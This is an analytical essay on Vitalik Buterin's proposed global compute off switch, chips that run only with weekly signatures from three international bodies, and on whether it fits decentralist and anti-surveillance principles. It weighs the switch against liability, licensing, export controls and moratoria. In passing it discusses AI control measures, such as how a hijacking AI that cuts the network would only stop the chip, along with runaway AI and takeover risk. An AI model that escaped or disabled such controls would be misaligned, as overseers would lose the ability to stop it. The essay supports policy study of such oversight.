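# Is a global compute off switch consistent with decentralist and anti-surveillance principles?

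## What is the proposed off switch, and which principles is it judged by?

A global compute off switch is a standing technical ability to stop most of the world's industrial AI hardware. "Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI systems, most of which is in data centres full of specialised chips. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposed such a switch as an emergency measure, for use if AI came close to causing a catastrophe. Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, also originated defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, a philosophy that objects to giving central authorities more power. An off switch seems to involve a great deal of central power. Whether it is consistent with d/acc depends on exactly what he proposed and what the philosophy's principles require.

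### What d/acc asks for

Buterin first set out d/acc in a 2023 essay, *My Techno-Optimism*, and developed it in the 2025 essay. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. "Differential" means that people should put their effort into technologies that help them defend themselves, rather than speeding up all technology alike or working on the kinds that mostly help attackers. The 2023 essay concentrated on physical defence, biological defence, cyber-defence and what Buterin calls info-defence (tools that help people judge what is true).

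The 2025 essay illustrates his idea with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears and nobody orders a lockdown. People carry pocket air testers, vaccine instructions are open-source, and about 60 percent of the population wear masks when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. Filtered indoor air has already cut transmission a good deal, and the outbreak dies out within two months.

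Buterin argues that defence and decentralisation support each other. Decentralised, liberal societies do well where defence is easy. Where it is hard, a war of all against all, ending in rule by the strongest, is more likely. AI adds to this worry. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, he said that if every AI grows exponentially, a developer who is behind stays behind by the same factor, so the balance of power stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In the worst case, one discovery puts whoever makes it far ahead of everyone else.

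Buterin explains the philosophy largely by describing what would be left if part of it were removed. Without "defensive", it would be a decentralised form of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that technological progress, including AI, should go as fast as possible without central steering. Buterin grants that this might prevent a global dictatorship by one particular faction. But where attack is easier than defence, he says, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, and of someone stepping in as protector and then holding power permanently. He adds that decentralised e/acc offers no good solution if humans as a whole lose power to AIs.

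Without "decentralised", safety comes from a strong centre, and he objects that the centre is often the source of the danger. Using Covid as his example, he writes that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic (a disputed claim that his point does not depend on), that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge airborne spread, and that coercive distancing rules and vaccine mandates led to a lasting political backlash.

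Dropping "acceleration" would mean slowing technology down. Buterin thinks this would forgo enormous benefits and would be unstable in any world that isn't totalitarian, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He allows that slowing can work for a time, and counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

An off switch is therefore in tension with two parts of d/acc, because it slows AI and does so through central control. An e/acc supporter would attack the slowdown first. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, an a16z crypto podcast debate between Buterin and the e/acc advocate Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos"), contrasts advancing as quickly as possible with accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. People who share Buterin's distrust of central authority object to the central control instead, and he finds that harder to answer because he agrees with their premise.

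### The soft pause

Buterin proposed the switch in response to a criticism from AI safety researchers, which he calls the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay. They told him that his defensive technologies might suit a world with fifty years to prepare, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) another three years after that. On that schedule, speeding up the good technologies would not be enough, and someone would have to slow the dangerous ones. So he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time as short as five years.

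His first answer was legal liability for the people who use, deploy or develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. The switch is his second answer. He would support building it only if he became convinced that liability was too weak, and using it only if real warning signs arrived.

A *soft pause* is one use of the switch. The essay describes it as follows:

- It cuts the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent.
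- It lasts one to two years, at a critical period, to give humanity time to prepare.
- It applies to industrial-scale AI hardware and leaves consumer hardware alone.
- Each covered machine keeps running only if it receives, once a week, three signatures out of three from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military affiliation.
- The signatures are device-independent, so the same ones work for every machine.

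A "trusted" chip is an extra component that manufacturers would build into AI hardware and that the hardware's owner could not easily tamper with. A cryptographic signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Buterin suggests, as an option, that the hardware also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would presumably stop the signers from giving permission in secret.

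In an ordinary week, three bodies might each sign and publish the same short message, which permits all chips to run until next Monday. Data-centre operators fetch the signatures and pass them to their machines. The trusted chip in each machine checks all three and, if they are valid, lets the hardware work for another week. Any one signer can start a pause by ceasing to sign, which raises a large, separate question about the distribution of power. Because the message names no particular machine, a signer cannot let one company's chips run without letting everyone's run. Defenders of the design rest much of their case on this all-or-nothing property.

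Buterin also mentions a simpler approach that others had already explored, which is to require owners to register their AI hardware and let inspectors verify its location. This would create a chip registry, a record of which AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. A registry can't stop a chip by itself, so governments would still have to order the shutdown, and they could exempt whomever they liked.

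Under the signature scheme, a covered chip either runs or stops, so nobody could set the world's compute to a chosen level such as 5 percent. The 1 to 10 percent that would survive a pause seems to be hardware outside the scheme, namely consumer devices and machines in small countries that refuse to join. Buterin deliberately accepts this gap because he thinks closing it would take a dystopian effort. The range is wide, since a 90 percent cut would leave ten times as much compute as a 99 percent cut. Because manufacturers would add the trusted chip to new hardware, the switch could reach either figure only after equipped machines had replaced most of the older ones.

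In the specification, Buterin writes that the value of one to two extra years "should not be overstated", but he must mean *understated*, because the same sentence says that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of work in complacent conditions. Taken literally, the phrase would mean that the extra time is a minor benefit, when the whole proposal depends on its being worth a lot. The hundred-to-one ratio is a figure of speech with no calculation behind it, and how much a pause would help remains an open question.

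He was still defending the idea almost a year later, when the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building large AI data centres in December 2025. Basu reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that Buterin replied on X by proposing a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent if the risks became more acute, instead of slowing AI now. He also wanted the debate to distinguish enormous data centres from smaller and decentralised AI systems. A moratorium burdens developers from its first day, while the switch, on Buterin's account, burdens them little until somebody uses it.

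### Plan A

Much of the recent argument about chip controls concerns a bigger scheme called Plan A. In this scenario, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, says the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides audit, and together raise a shared limit on AI capability.

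Plan A aims for a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026) lasting perhaps a decade. It would supervise the industry throughout, whereas Buterin's switch would sit idle until an emergency and then stop everything it covers for a year or two. The schemes also differ in who could halt chips, since under Plan A either Washington or Beijing could eventually do so alone. An objection that succeeds against one scheme may therefore not apply to the other.

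### Decentralised in which sense?

Long before d/acc, Buterin (2017) complained in *The meaning of decentralization* that supporters of one blockchain design would call a rival "centralized" as a decisive argument against it, though hardly anyone had defined the term well. He proposed splitting the term into three largely independent questions.

FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, a reprint of the essay, distinguishes three kinds of decentralisation. Architectural decentralisation depends on how many physical computers make up a system and how many can fail at once without bringing it down. Political decentralisation depends on how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers. Logical decentralisation concerns the system's data and how people interact with it. Jonak, an analyst at the University of Warsaw who summarised the essay, describes logical decentralisation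 as a question of whether the logic, data and patterns of use are spread across the physical machinery.

A blockchain is decentralised in some senses and centralised in another. Many computers run it and no single organisation is supposed to control it, but it gives its users the convenience of one central database. In *The Meaning of Decentralization*, Buterin calls this logical centralisation arguably good in many cases. He also warns that architectural centralisation often, though not necessarily, leads to political centralisation.

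*The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), disputes this scheme. It argues that only the political sense is useful, because people mean that one when they worry that a network is too centralised, and that computer scientists already had the terms "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the architectural sense.

The finer division is useful for judging the off switch. Architecturally, the world's AI industry would hardly change on an ordinary day, with the same data centres in the same countries. Logically, the switch is centralised by design, because one weekly message determines the state of every covered chip, but Buterin says logical centralisation is often harmless. The dispute is mainly political, over who controls the signatures and whether sending every chip the same message leaves those people with more or less discretion.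 Settling it requires the same evidence under a16z's narrower definition as under Buterin's wider one.

### Three objections that go by the name of surveillance

The anti-surveillance principle has no founding essay of this kind, and people use the word "surveillance" for complaints that have different remedies. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon", and it rejects the charge. Such phrases can refer to at least three separate objections.

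One objection is to collecting data on what people say, whom they meet and where they go. Buterin cites an extreme case, a hypothetical world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Astral Codex Ten describes a milder form of data collection that already exists. About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities to a ChatGPT user who, months later, carried out a mass shooting in Canada. They could have that debate only because staff could read what the user had typed.

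Another objection is to the tracking of property. Plan A would require chip factories, chip buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need further permission to resell. The registry would mostly list companies, and the goods are expensive and specialised (an H100, a leading AI chip made by Nvidia, costs $40,000 according to the blog). People who care only about the privacy of individuals may not mind this, but it will bother people who think that governments should not keep inventories of powerful tools, because a government needs an inventory before it can confiscate them.

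The last objection is to outside control over what a person's own device may do, and it applies even if no data is collected. A chip that stops when a signature fails to arrive need not report anything about its owner, but the owner no longer has the final say over whether it runs. Buterin writes that his design would avoid putting "spy chips or kill switches" in consumer laptops, which rules out both an offence against privacy (spy chips) and a separate offence against ownership (kill switches).

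Plan A comes closer to the second. If production of consumer hardware looks set to roughly double, the plan suggests a cap-and-trade system, a redesign of consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or both. According to the blog, none of this amounts to a surveillance state. That is a fair answer to the objection about data, but it doesn't address the objection about ownership.

The same goes for open-weight models, AI systems whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Plan A would ban the training of new ones after 2030. Astral Codex Ten concedes that this is a real loss of freedom but denies that it involves surveillance, since companies would stop making the models and nobody would search private computers for them. Both claims can be true if the three objections are considered separately.

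### What "consistent" could mean

On a strict reading, decentralist principles rule out any scheme with a central control point, so the off switch fails however it is designed. Buterin's definition of d/acc partly supports this reading, because he says that defensive technology should not rely on handing more power to centralised authorities. But the strict reading would also rule out much that decentralists tolerate, and Buterin does not seem to hold it, since he describes centralised control as a spectrum.

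On a comparative reading, the test is instead whether the switch is the least centralising of the adequate responses to the danger. Buterin reasons this way when he looks for rules that would trigger his worries about regulation "the least", and when he says that *if* we must limit people, it is better to limit everyone on an equal footing. Astral Codex Ten applies the same reasoning to critics of Plan A, arguing that anyone who rejects the plan's way of preventing an AI company or its government from taking an outsized share of power needs to explain the alternative. Which responses count as adequate depends largely on how dangerous one thinks AI is, so people who agree entirely about liberty can still reach opposite verdicts on the switch. Someone who thinks the danger slight will find ordinary law adequate and the switch needlessly centralising, while someone who expects superintelligence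 within a few years may find ordinary law useless.

The two readings also explain why the argument so often ends without agreement. Defenders of the switch never denied that it is a central control point, so a critic who shows this doesn't persuade them. When they show that some other policy would concentrate power more, that doesn't matter to someone who holds the strict view.

On a conditional reading, a central control is acceptable if it comes with stated safeguards, and only while they hold. Buterin's specification already lists several: a signer without military ties, the same signature for every machine, and an exemption for consumer hardware. Whether the switch is acceptable then depends on both engineering and politics: whether those safeguards would work, who could change them, and what would happen to the switch if someone did.

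## Why do its defenders call it the least abusable kind of AI regulation?

Buterin distrusts regulation in general, so his specification lists safeguards. He sets out his reasons for that distrust before he describes the switch, and his complaints about other rules best explain why he thinks this one would be harder to misuse.

### Rules fitted to the present

Buterin's main example is SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt by further training). Developers would have had to do some safety testing before releasing these models, and would have been liable if they took too little care. Critics called the bill a threat to open source, but Buterin disagreed because the thresholds were so high that even Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta,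 probably fell below them.

In retrospect, Buterin found a different fault with the bill, writing that it was "overfitted" to its own moment, like most regulation. In statistics, a model is overfitted if it follows the quirks of one set of data so closely that it does badly on the next. The bill's $100 million training-cost threshold would catch dangerous models only while they are expensive to train. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that Buterin rates as state of the art for its time, reportedly cost $6 million. OpenAI's o1 exposed another gap, because models like it shift spending from training to inference, which means running the finished model. A developer could stay well under the threshold in training and then spend heavily on letting the model work longer on each problem.

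Overfitting affects how easily a regulation can be abused, as well as how well it works. When a threshold becomes outdated, someone has to revise it, and a regulator who can revise thresholds has more discretion than one who only applies them. Buterin doesn't make this link when he discusses SB 1047, but later in the essay he objects both that central planning gives control to elites who might abuse it and that it often overfits.

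He also complains that governments exempt their own militaries from safety rules, although he thinks militaries are the likeliest source of an AI catastrophe.

### Why liability comes first

Under liability, his preferred policy, people whose actions cause legally actionable damage can be sued. Liability doesn't specify a technology or a training cost, so it can't go out of date as SB 1047's thresholds did. It also doesn't require anyone to ask an official for permission before building something.

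Buterin would put liability as close as possible to the user, who decides what the AI does. A company liable for everything its customers do has a reason to check their identities, monitor them, keep its models closed and refuse service to whole regions. But a user may be poor or anonymous, which leaves nobody to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer is big enough to be worth suing, so developers would still want to sell products that keep their customers out of court. He grants that the objection has some force, and would accept liability for developers and for deployers (companies that offer AI as a service) as well. For them he suggests a "tax" on control, under which a developer could either build something it doesn't control, or keep control and use 20 percent of it for purposes that society sets.

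Liability also encourages decentralised defence. If the owner of a hijacked data centre shares responsibility for what an AI does with it, all owners have a reason to secure their machines, without a ministry telling them how. Buterin still wouldn't apply liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits can keep small innovators out.

Liability works poorly in an emergency. Courts mostly act after the harm, militaries can often ignore them, and damages are worthless after a large enough catastrophe. Buterin's fallback for that case is the switch. He never calls it the least abusable kind of regulation, and he ranks liability above it. His reasoning supports at most the claim that the switch is the hardest to abuse of the controls strong enough to stop AI quickly.

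### The argument, premise by premise

1. Until somebody uses the switch, it does developers little harm. (A prediction, mostly about politics.)
2. When somebody uses it, it stops every covered chip alike. (A fact about the design.)
3. It spares consumer devices. (A fact about the design as proposed. That it will stay so is a prediction about politics.)
4. It works however developers train their models. (Partly a fact about the design and partly a prediction about technology.)
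5. The signers can only let the chips run or stop them, and so small a range of actions can't serve other ends. (The range is a fact about the design. What people could do with it is a prediction about politics.)

Defenders conclude from these premises that the switch is harder to abuse than any other control of similar strength. Buterin states the first four premises in roughly these words, and the fifth is implicit in the all-or-nothing property.

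The claim that an unused switch is nearly harmless is true of the weekly routine, since fetching a short message costs a data-centre operator almost nothing, but it may not hold for financing. A bank lending for a data centre would have to consider the chance that the building earns nothing for two years. If lenders thought a pause likely, they would charge more, and developers would pay that extra cost even if nobody ever used the switch. How much more they would pay depends on how far investors trust the signers.

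Equal treatment is the strongest part of the case, because it follows from the cryptography. An official who dislikes one laboratory can delay its licence application, but a signer has no message that stops that laboratory alone. A government that abused the switch would also halt its own companies along with everyone else's. But a pause that treats all chips equally would still affect people unequally. A cloud-computing company would lose most of its business, while a country with few data centres would lose very little. The signatures also can't stop chips that a government orders without the trusted component. Buterin relies on random inspections to catch those, so equal treatment also depends on governments admitting inspectors.

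He expects people to resist extending the scheme to consumer devices because going online every week for a signature would annoy them. That is a guess about public opinion, and it may not hold as AI gets cheaper to run.

The switch avoids SB 1047's problem because it removes a share of whatever compute exists at the time, instead of relying on a fixed dollar threshold. It stops covered chips whether they are training a model or running one, so even a model as cheap as DeepSeek v3 would stop if it ran on them. Buterin adds that AI quality has depended heavily on compute through several generations of the technology, so cutting compute by 10 to 100 times could decide a fast contest between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it.

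DeepSeek v3 also complicates this argument. The efficiency that made the $100 million threshold obsolete also lets developers do more with the 1 to 10 percent of compute that a pause would leave. Buterin largely accepts this. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier, and he calls both liability and the switch stopgaps.

The signatures allow only a small range of actions, and give nobody a way to read a user's prompts, ban a topic or fine a company. The signers could still have considerable power, just as someone who could only shut off a city's water could extract a lot by threatening to do it.

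### The switch beside its alternatives

Defenders who call it "least abusable" are comparing it with several different kinds of regulation. Developer licensing would require a company to get official approval before training or releasing a powerful model. Customer identity checks, known in banking as "know your customer" rules, would require AI or cloud companies to establish who is using their services. Export controls restrict which foreigners may buy chips or use models. A data-centre moratorium stops new construction. The table describes each in its usual form, and particular laws could differ.

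| Policy | Who is affected | Discretion of officials | Can they single out one party? | Data gathered | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Owners of covered chips and everyone who relies on them | Only whether and when to stop the chips, and when to restart them | Not through the signatures | None through the signatures; inspectors need some knowledge of where chips are | Chips restart when signing resumes; the component stays in the hardware |
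| Liability | People and companies whose actions cause damage | Little in advance; courts decide afterwards | Yes, but a claimant has to prove a case | Evidence for lawsuits, plus records that companies keep to protect themselves | Losers can appeal; legislators can repeal the rule |
| Developer licensing | Developers of powerful models | Wide: approve, delay, refuse or attach conditions | Yes | Development plans and test results | An agency can grant a licence later, but the developer has lost the time |
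| Customer identity checks | Users of AI and cloud services | Moderate: whom companies must refuse | Yes, down to one person | Names, documents and perhaps records of use | Access is easy to restore; collected data is hard to erase |
| Export controls | Foreign buyers and the companies that supply them | Wide: which countries, firms and products | Yes | Records of buyers, shipments and end uses | A government can lift them quickly, though buyers may have found other suppliers |
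| Data-centre moratorium | Companies planning new sites, and nearby communities | Little, unless the law allows waivers | By place or size, or through waivers | Little beyond building plans | Construction can resume, after a delay |

The switch is harder to abuse than licensing, identity checks and export controls, because each of those works by deciding who gets permission, which lets officials single out a company. In June 2026, for example, the US government used an export control to ban Claude Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, welcomed the ban as proof that governments can pause AI, but conceded that officials had acted from bad motives and "like a clown show". Prakash Narayanan, a host of the livestream on which Shapira appeared, said that several commentators found this kind of regulation selective and almost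 vengeful. With device-independent signatures, officials with a grudge against Anthropic could have stopped it only by stopping its rivals too.

That bluntness makes the switch unsuitable for ordinary problems. If one model turned out to help people make pathogens, a regulator would want to withdraw that model, not halt every other service that runs on the same kind of chip. Governments would therefore probably keep their selective powers and hold the switch in addition to them. A government with a grudge against one company could then still use those selective powers against it, and the comparison in the table would show only that the new power is less selective than the old ones. The switch reduces abuse overall only if governments adopt it instead of something more selective.

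The harm an abuse could do matters, as well as the number of ways to commit it. A corrupt signer could stop most of the industry, which is worse than anything else in the table could do. A corrupt licensing official, for example, can ruin a company.

A moratorium is arguably harder to abuse than the off switch. It gathers very little data, puts no new component in any chip and leaves existing data centres running, so nobody gains a means of stopping them. But legislators can write exemptions into it, and it does nothing about the compute that already exists.

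### Equal limits or a decisive lead

Because Buterin insists on treating everyone alike, he also rejects the best-known plan for limiting AI hardware by force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive advantage in AI and then, in Buterin's summary, essentially force China to sign a protocol limiting how many machines it may run. Buterin thinks export controls rest on a similar attitude: "we trust our side, but not the other side".

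He calls Aschenbrenner's approach risky and says it could combine the flaws of a race between several powers with those of centralisation. During the race, each side has a reason to neglect safety so that it doesn't fall behind. If one side then wins, it sets limits on the other without being subject to any itself. A decentralist who fears permanent rule by whoever gets ahead would prefer a switch that also stops the winner's machines.

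One could reply on Aschenbrenner's behalf that equal limits need China's consent, and that a country with a commanding lead has something to bargain with. Buterin does not explain how Washington and Beijing would agree. He says only that people should "do the hard work of actually trying to cooperate".

Some evidence suggests that limits would be easier to accept if they applied equally to everyone. Sanders's Senate office announced the moratorium bill he proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, which cited two heads of leading AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did the same. A moratorium in one country meets neither condition,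 but a global switch would come closer. Still, executives risk little by promising restraint on a condition that may never be met.

### Buterin on data-centre moratoria

Sanders's call for a national moratorium, on 16 December 2025, was probably the first from a member of Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). Buterin responded the next day with a list of arguments on both sides, though Basu presented the response as a disagreement. *Vitalik* (energy001@Brenda, 2026) reproduces the post's opening lines. Buterin's first argument *for* a moratorium was "slowdown gud". His argument against it was that the pause button was more useful. He then added, in the moratorium's favour, that it would open the debate he wanted about different kinds of hardware. So he regarded the moratorium as second best, but didn't reject it.

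The ranking fits his contrast between "wartime mode" and complacency. People would presumably be alert when a pause follows an alarming event, but they might not be when a moratorium begins on an ordinary day.

He also objected that developers could easily evade a moratorium. *Vitalik Proposes Crypto Solutions to Cut AI Energy Use* (2025) mentions splitting large sites into smaller ones, moving to countries with lenient rules, and linking consumer machines into a hidden supercomputer. A chip-level switch would work better against the first two, because a covered chip needs weekly signatures whatever the size or country of the site, but it would not prevent the third.

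Between this post and the one of November 2026, Buterin became more sympathetic to the movement against data centres. The crypto news site Coinlive reports that he was open to "anti-data-center populism" and thought that restricting the supply of industrial hardware could be a practical, non-dystopian way to delay human-level AI. He said that opposing data centres in densely populated areas would achieve little alone, but that any big change needs a first step. He thought a 10- to 100-fold reduction in compute was feasible if nothing else changed, or 100- to 10,000-fold compared with a future where chip design keeps improving. A 10- to 100-fold reduction matches the soft pause's 90 to 99 percent, but a limit on supply works continuously, so it lacks the soft pause's advantage of staying unused until an emergency.

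In his debate with Verdon, Coinlive reports, he said that human-level AI in eight years would be safer than in four.

Then, on 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and Sanders renewed his call for a national moratorium. Frances (2026), writing for the crypto news site Coinspeaker, reports the post that Buterin published five days later. He disagreed with the "strong emotional reaction" against the anti-data-centre movement and concluded that slower growth in compute "seems quite net good". He gave three reasons, and said that none of them needed "doomer" premises:

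- Better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, or probably sooner, what bigger ones could have done in two.
- The world needs all the time it can get to harden itself against cyberattacks and biological risks.
- Much besides AI holds scientific research back, so delaying AI by a year would delay science by much less than a year.

The first reason limits the benefit of slower building as much as the harm. If algorithms make up the lost ground within about two years, people building defences gain two years at most. The case then depends on the second and third reasons, which together amount to the claim that the extra time would help defence more than the lost AI would have helped research. Buterin asserts this in a short post and offers no estimate. He also hedges, saying that even if the slowdown proved a mistake, it would be no worse than ten or more other political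 things.

The November post changes only the emphasis of the December one. Buterin had already listed slowing down as a benefit, and now he argued that this benefit outweighs the downside. As Frances reports it, he neither endorses Sanders's national ban in the post nor withdraws his preference for a pause button. The two policies are compatible, since slower building limits future compute and the switch would cut existing compute. Buterin also disliked vast build-outs before he wrote either post. According to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says Sam Altman should not get $7 trillion funding*, he opposed Altman, the head of OpenAI, getting that sum for AI chips and preferred open models on consumer hardware.

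But the November argument also suggests a stronger alternative to the switch. Slower building might delay AI by up to two years, about as long as a soft pause, without giving anyone the power to stop other people's machines. It may not need a law. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue that AI stocks were already falling before the November vote because investors doubted that revenue would match spending. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner of $7 trillion in infrastructure spending through 2030 against $3.6 trillion in related revenue. For a decentralist, a delay from thousands of separate decisions by lenders and local voters is clearly preferable to one that three signers control. But nobody can time such a delay to coincide with a warning sign, which is the purpose of the switch.

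## Who gains power when chips need permission to keep running?

Under Buterin's rule, three signers must all approve every week to keep an industry's chips running, so any one of them could impose a pause by refusing to sign. Requiring all three signatures protects against chips running when they should stop, but not against one signer halting them wrongly. The rule sounds like a strong safeguard because people know similar ones from shared bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, where signatures release money and requiring more of them makes a wrongful payment harder.

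A chip that needs a weekly message to keep running will stop if its owner, or an AI that has taken it over, cuts the network connection. This is a practical advantage over a chip that runs until it is ordered to stop, because cutting the connection would block the order. But the chip could also stop because a dispute, a budget crisis or a blunder inside one of the three bodies kept the message from being sent.

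### How many signatures?

Some made-up numbers can illustrate the trade-off, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose each signer has a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly refusing to sign when there is no emergency and, in a real emergency, a 20 percent chance of wrongly signing. Suppose also that the signers act independently and that nobody steals their signing keys.

If chips need all three signatures, one wrongful refusal is enough to halt them, so the probability of a wrongful halt is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent a year. A pause fails only if all three signers sign when they should refuse, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. The same reasoning gives the figures for looser rules.

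| Signatures needed to run | Chance of a wrongful halt, per year | Chance that a pause fails, in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 10.4% |
| One of three | 0.0008% | 48.8% |

If chips need all three signatures to keep running, the chance of at least one wrongful halt in ten years is about 45 percent. If they need two of the three, that chance falls to about 1.2 percent, but the pause fails in roughly one emergency in ten. If one signature is enough, wrongful halts practically disappear, but the pause fails in about half of emergencies, which leaves little reason to build the switch. Blockchain designers who set up emergency committees face a similar choice.

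Which rule is best depends on how likely an emergency is and how much harm each error does. Moving from two of three to three of three raises the yearly chance of a wrongful halt by about 5.8 percentage points, and lowers the chance that a pause fails by 9.6 points. If *p* is the chance of an emergency in a given year, the stricter rule is worth having roughly when:

0.096 × *p* × (harm of a failed pause) > 0.058 × (harm of a wrongful halt)

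If the yearly chance of an emergency is 1 percent, a failed pause would have to be about 60 times as harmful as a wrongful halt, and if the chance is 0.1 percent, about 600 times as harmful. People who think a failed pause could mean human extinction will accept either ratio, but those who think a pause would achieve little anyway will reject both.

These results depend on the signers making mistakes independently. If they always erred together, every threshold would give a 2 percent chance of a wrongful halt and a 20 percent chance of a failed pause. Real signers would probably fall between these extremes. In an emergency they would read many of the same reports and hear from the same companies, so 0.8 percent is likely too optimistic. Buterin's requirement that at least one signer have no military affiliation may help, because bodies with different loyalties are less likely to make the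 same error.

Adding signers would give more of the world a say, which a decentralist might want, but if chips need every signature, each new signer could also stop every chip. With the same 2 percent chance for each signer, the yearly chance of a wrongful halt would be 9.6 percent with five signers and 18.3 percent with ten.

The rule also determines how a pause ends. The chips restart only when all three bodies sign again, so one signer could prolong the halt until somebody replaced it or changed its mind. The signatures don't enforce Buterin's limit of one to two years. A designer could reduce this power by making chips accept two signatures if a year passes without all three.

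### Threatening everyone at once

Because permission is all-or-nothing, a signer can't single out a country, a firm or a dissident who rents a server, but can still threaten everyone at once.

Suppose one signer announces that it won't sign next Monday unless a particular country drops a tariff. The signer can't cut off that country alone, which protects the country from separate punishment but also gives every other country with data centres a reason to pressure it to give way, even if they have no quarrel with it. Because permission expires every week, the signer can set a new deadline each week, and it risks little by bluffing if it signs at the last moment.

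Whether the threat is believable depends on what the signer would lose by carrying it out. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that China could gain by stopping everyone's AI chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. The critic adds that Beijing might fear a halt by an unstable American president. Buterin's signers are international bodies, but a government with influence over one of them could reason the same way.

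A signer could also stop the chips to win a concession and claim that it had seen a danger. The critique explains why this lie would be hard to expose. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar stations can detect a launch, and each side knows that the other can. AI danger has no equivalent signal. The critic compares learning of it to hearing about a missile launch from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing.

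Rules about when to refuse would limit this discretion. The critic complains that Plan A has few details about how governments would settle disagreements without destroying each other's compute. The World Trade Organization, for example, is supposed to offer a procedure for disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the status quo, and invited better proposals. Buterin's specification has a similar gap, since it describes what happens when a signature is missing but not when a signer may withhold one.

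Buterin later made a proposal that could fill this gap. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints a 2026 comment in which Buterin suggests that both sides of the AI debate agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent or a super-pandemic. If enough of them occurred within a set time, everyone would become more open to a slowdown or pause. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that people would honour the agreement, because they have a long record of rushing past what they once called red lines. Triggers would work better against a wrongful halt, since a signer that refused to let chips run when unemployment was at 5 percent would at least have no excuse.

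### Equal halts with unequal effects

A halt that treats every chip alike can still change who is ahead, because the switch reaches a larger share of some people's hardware than of others'. Suppose one country has 40 units of compute and another has 10, and each has 2 of those units outside the scheme. The first country has four times as much compute before the halt, but the two are equal during it. A signer that favoured the second country would have a motive to refuse permission, and could do so without breaking any rule of equal treatment.

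The leading country can also gain if the deal collapses. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, works through an example using Plan A's figures. By 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, a ratio of roughly 2 to 1. Each side would also hold reserve chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal, and these would survive a collapse. The US would own 80 percent of the reserves and China 8 percent, so if the deal collapsed and each side lost its other chips, the American advantage would grow to 10 to 1.

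Before agreeing to the switch, a government would want to know what each rival would still have running during a pause. It would also have a reason to build up hardware outside the scheme, which would make the pause less effective.

### The power of the people who make the chips

A trusted chip has to store the three public keys it uses to check signatures. Whoever puts those keys into the chip effectively appoints the signers. Anyone who can update the keys later can replace a signer that refuses to sign with one that will. If nobody can update them, the collapse of one signing body would permanently stop the covered chips. A treaty could specify who may change the keys, but the manufacturers would have to implement that rule.

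Very few companies make AI chips. Astral Codex Ten lists Nvidia in the US and Huawei in China as examples of companies that can design them, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China as owners of factories that can produce them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. The switch is easier to build with so few manufacturers, because they could put the component into nearly all new hardware. Those companies, and the governments that can pressure them, would also have more influence over the switch than most states would.

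Astral Codex Ten says control over supply would be easy to establish, since the relevant companies are all in the US, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. If he is right, the final design would depend on who could delay the deal as well as on who had a good argument. That would spread power a little further than a deal with three signers would, but only to places with something the chip industry needs.

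Inspectors would have power too. Somebody would have to decide whether a data centre's chips contain the component, and what happens if they don't. Friedman makes a similar point about Plan A, whose parties would have to trust inspectors, rules of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes, even though its supporters call it "trustless".

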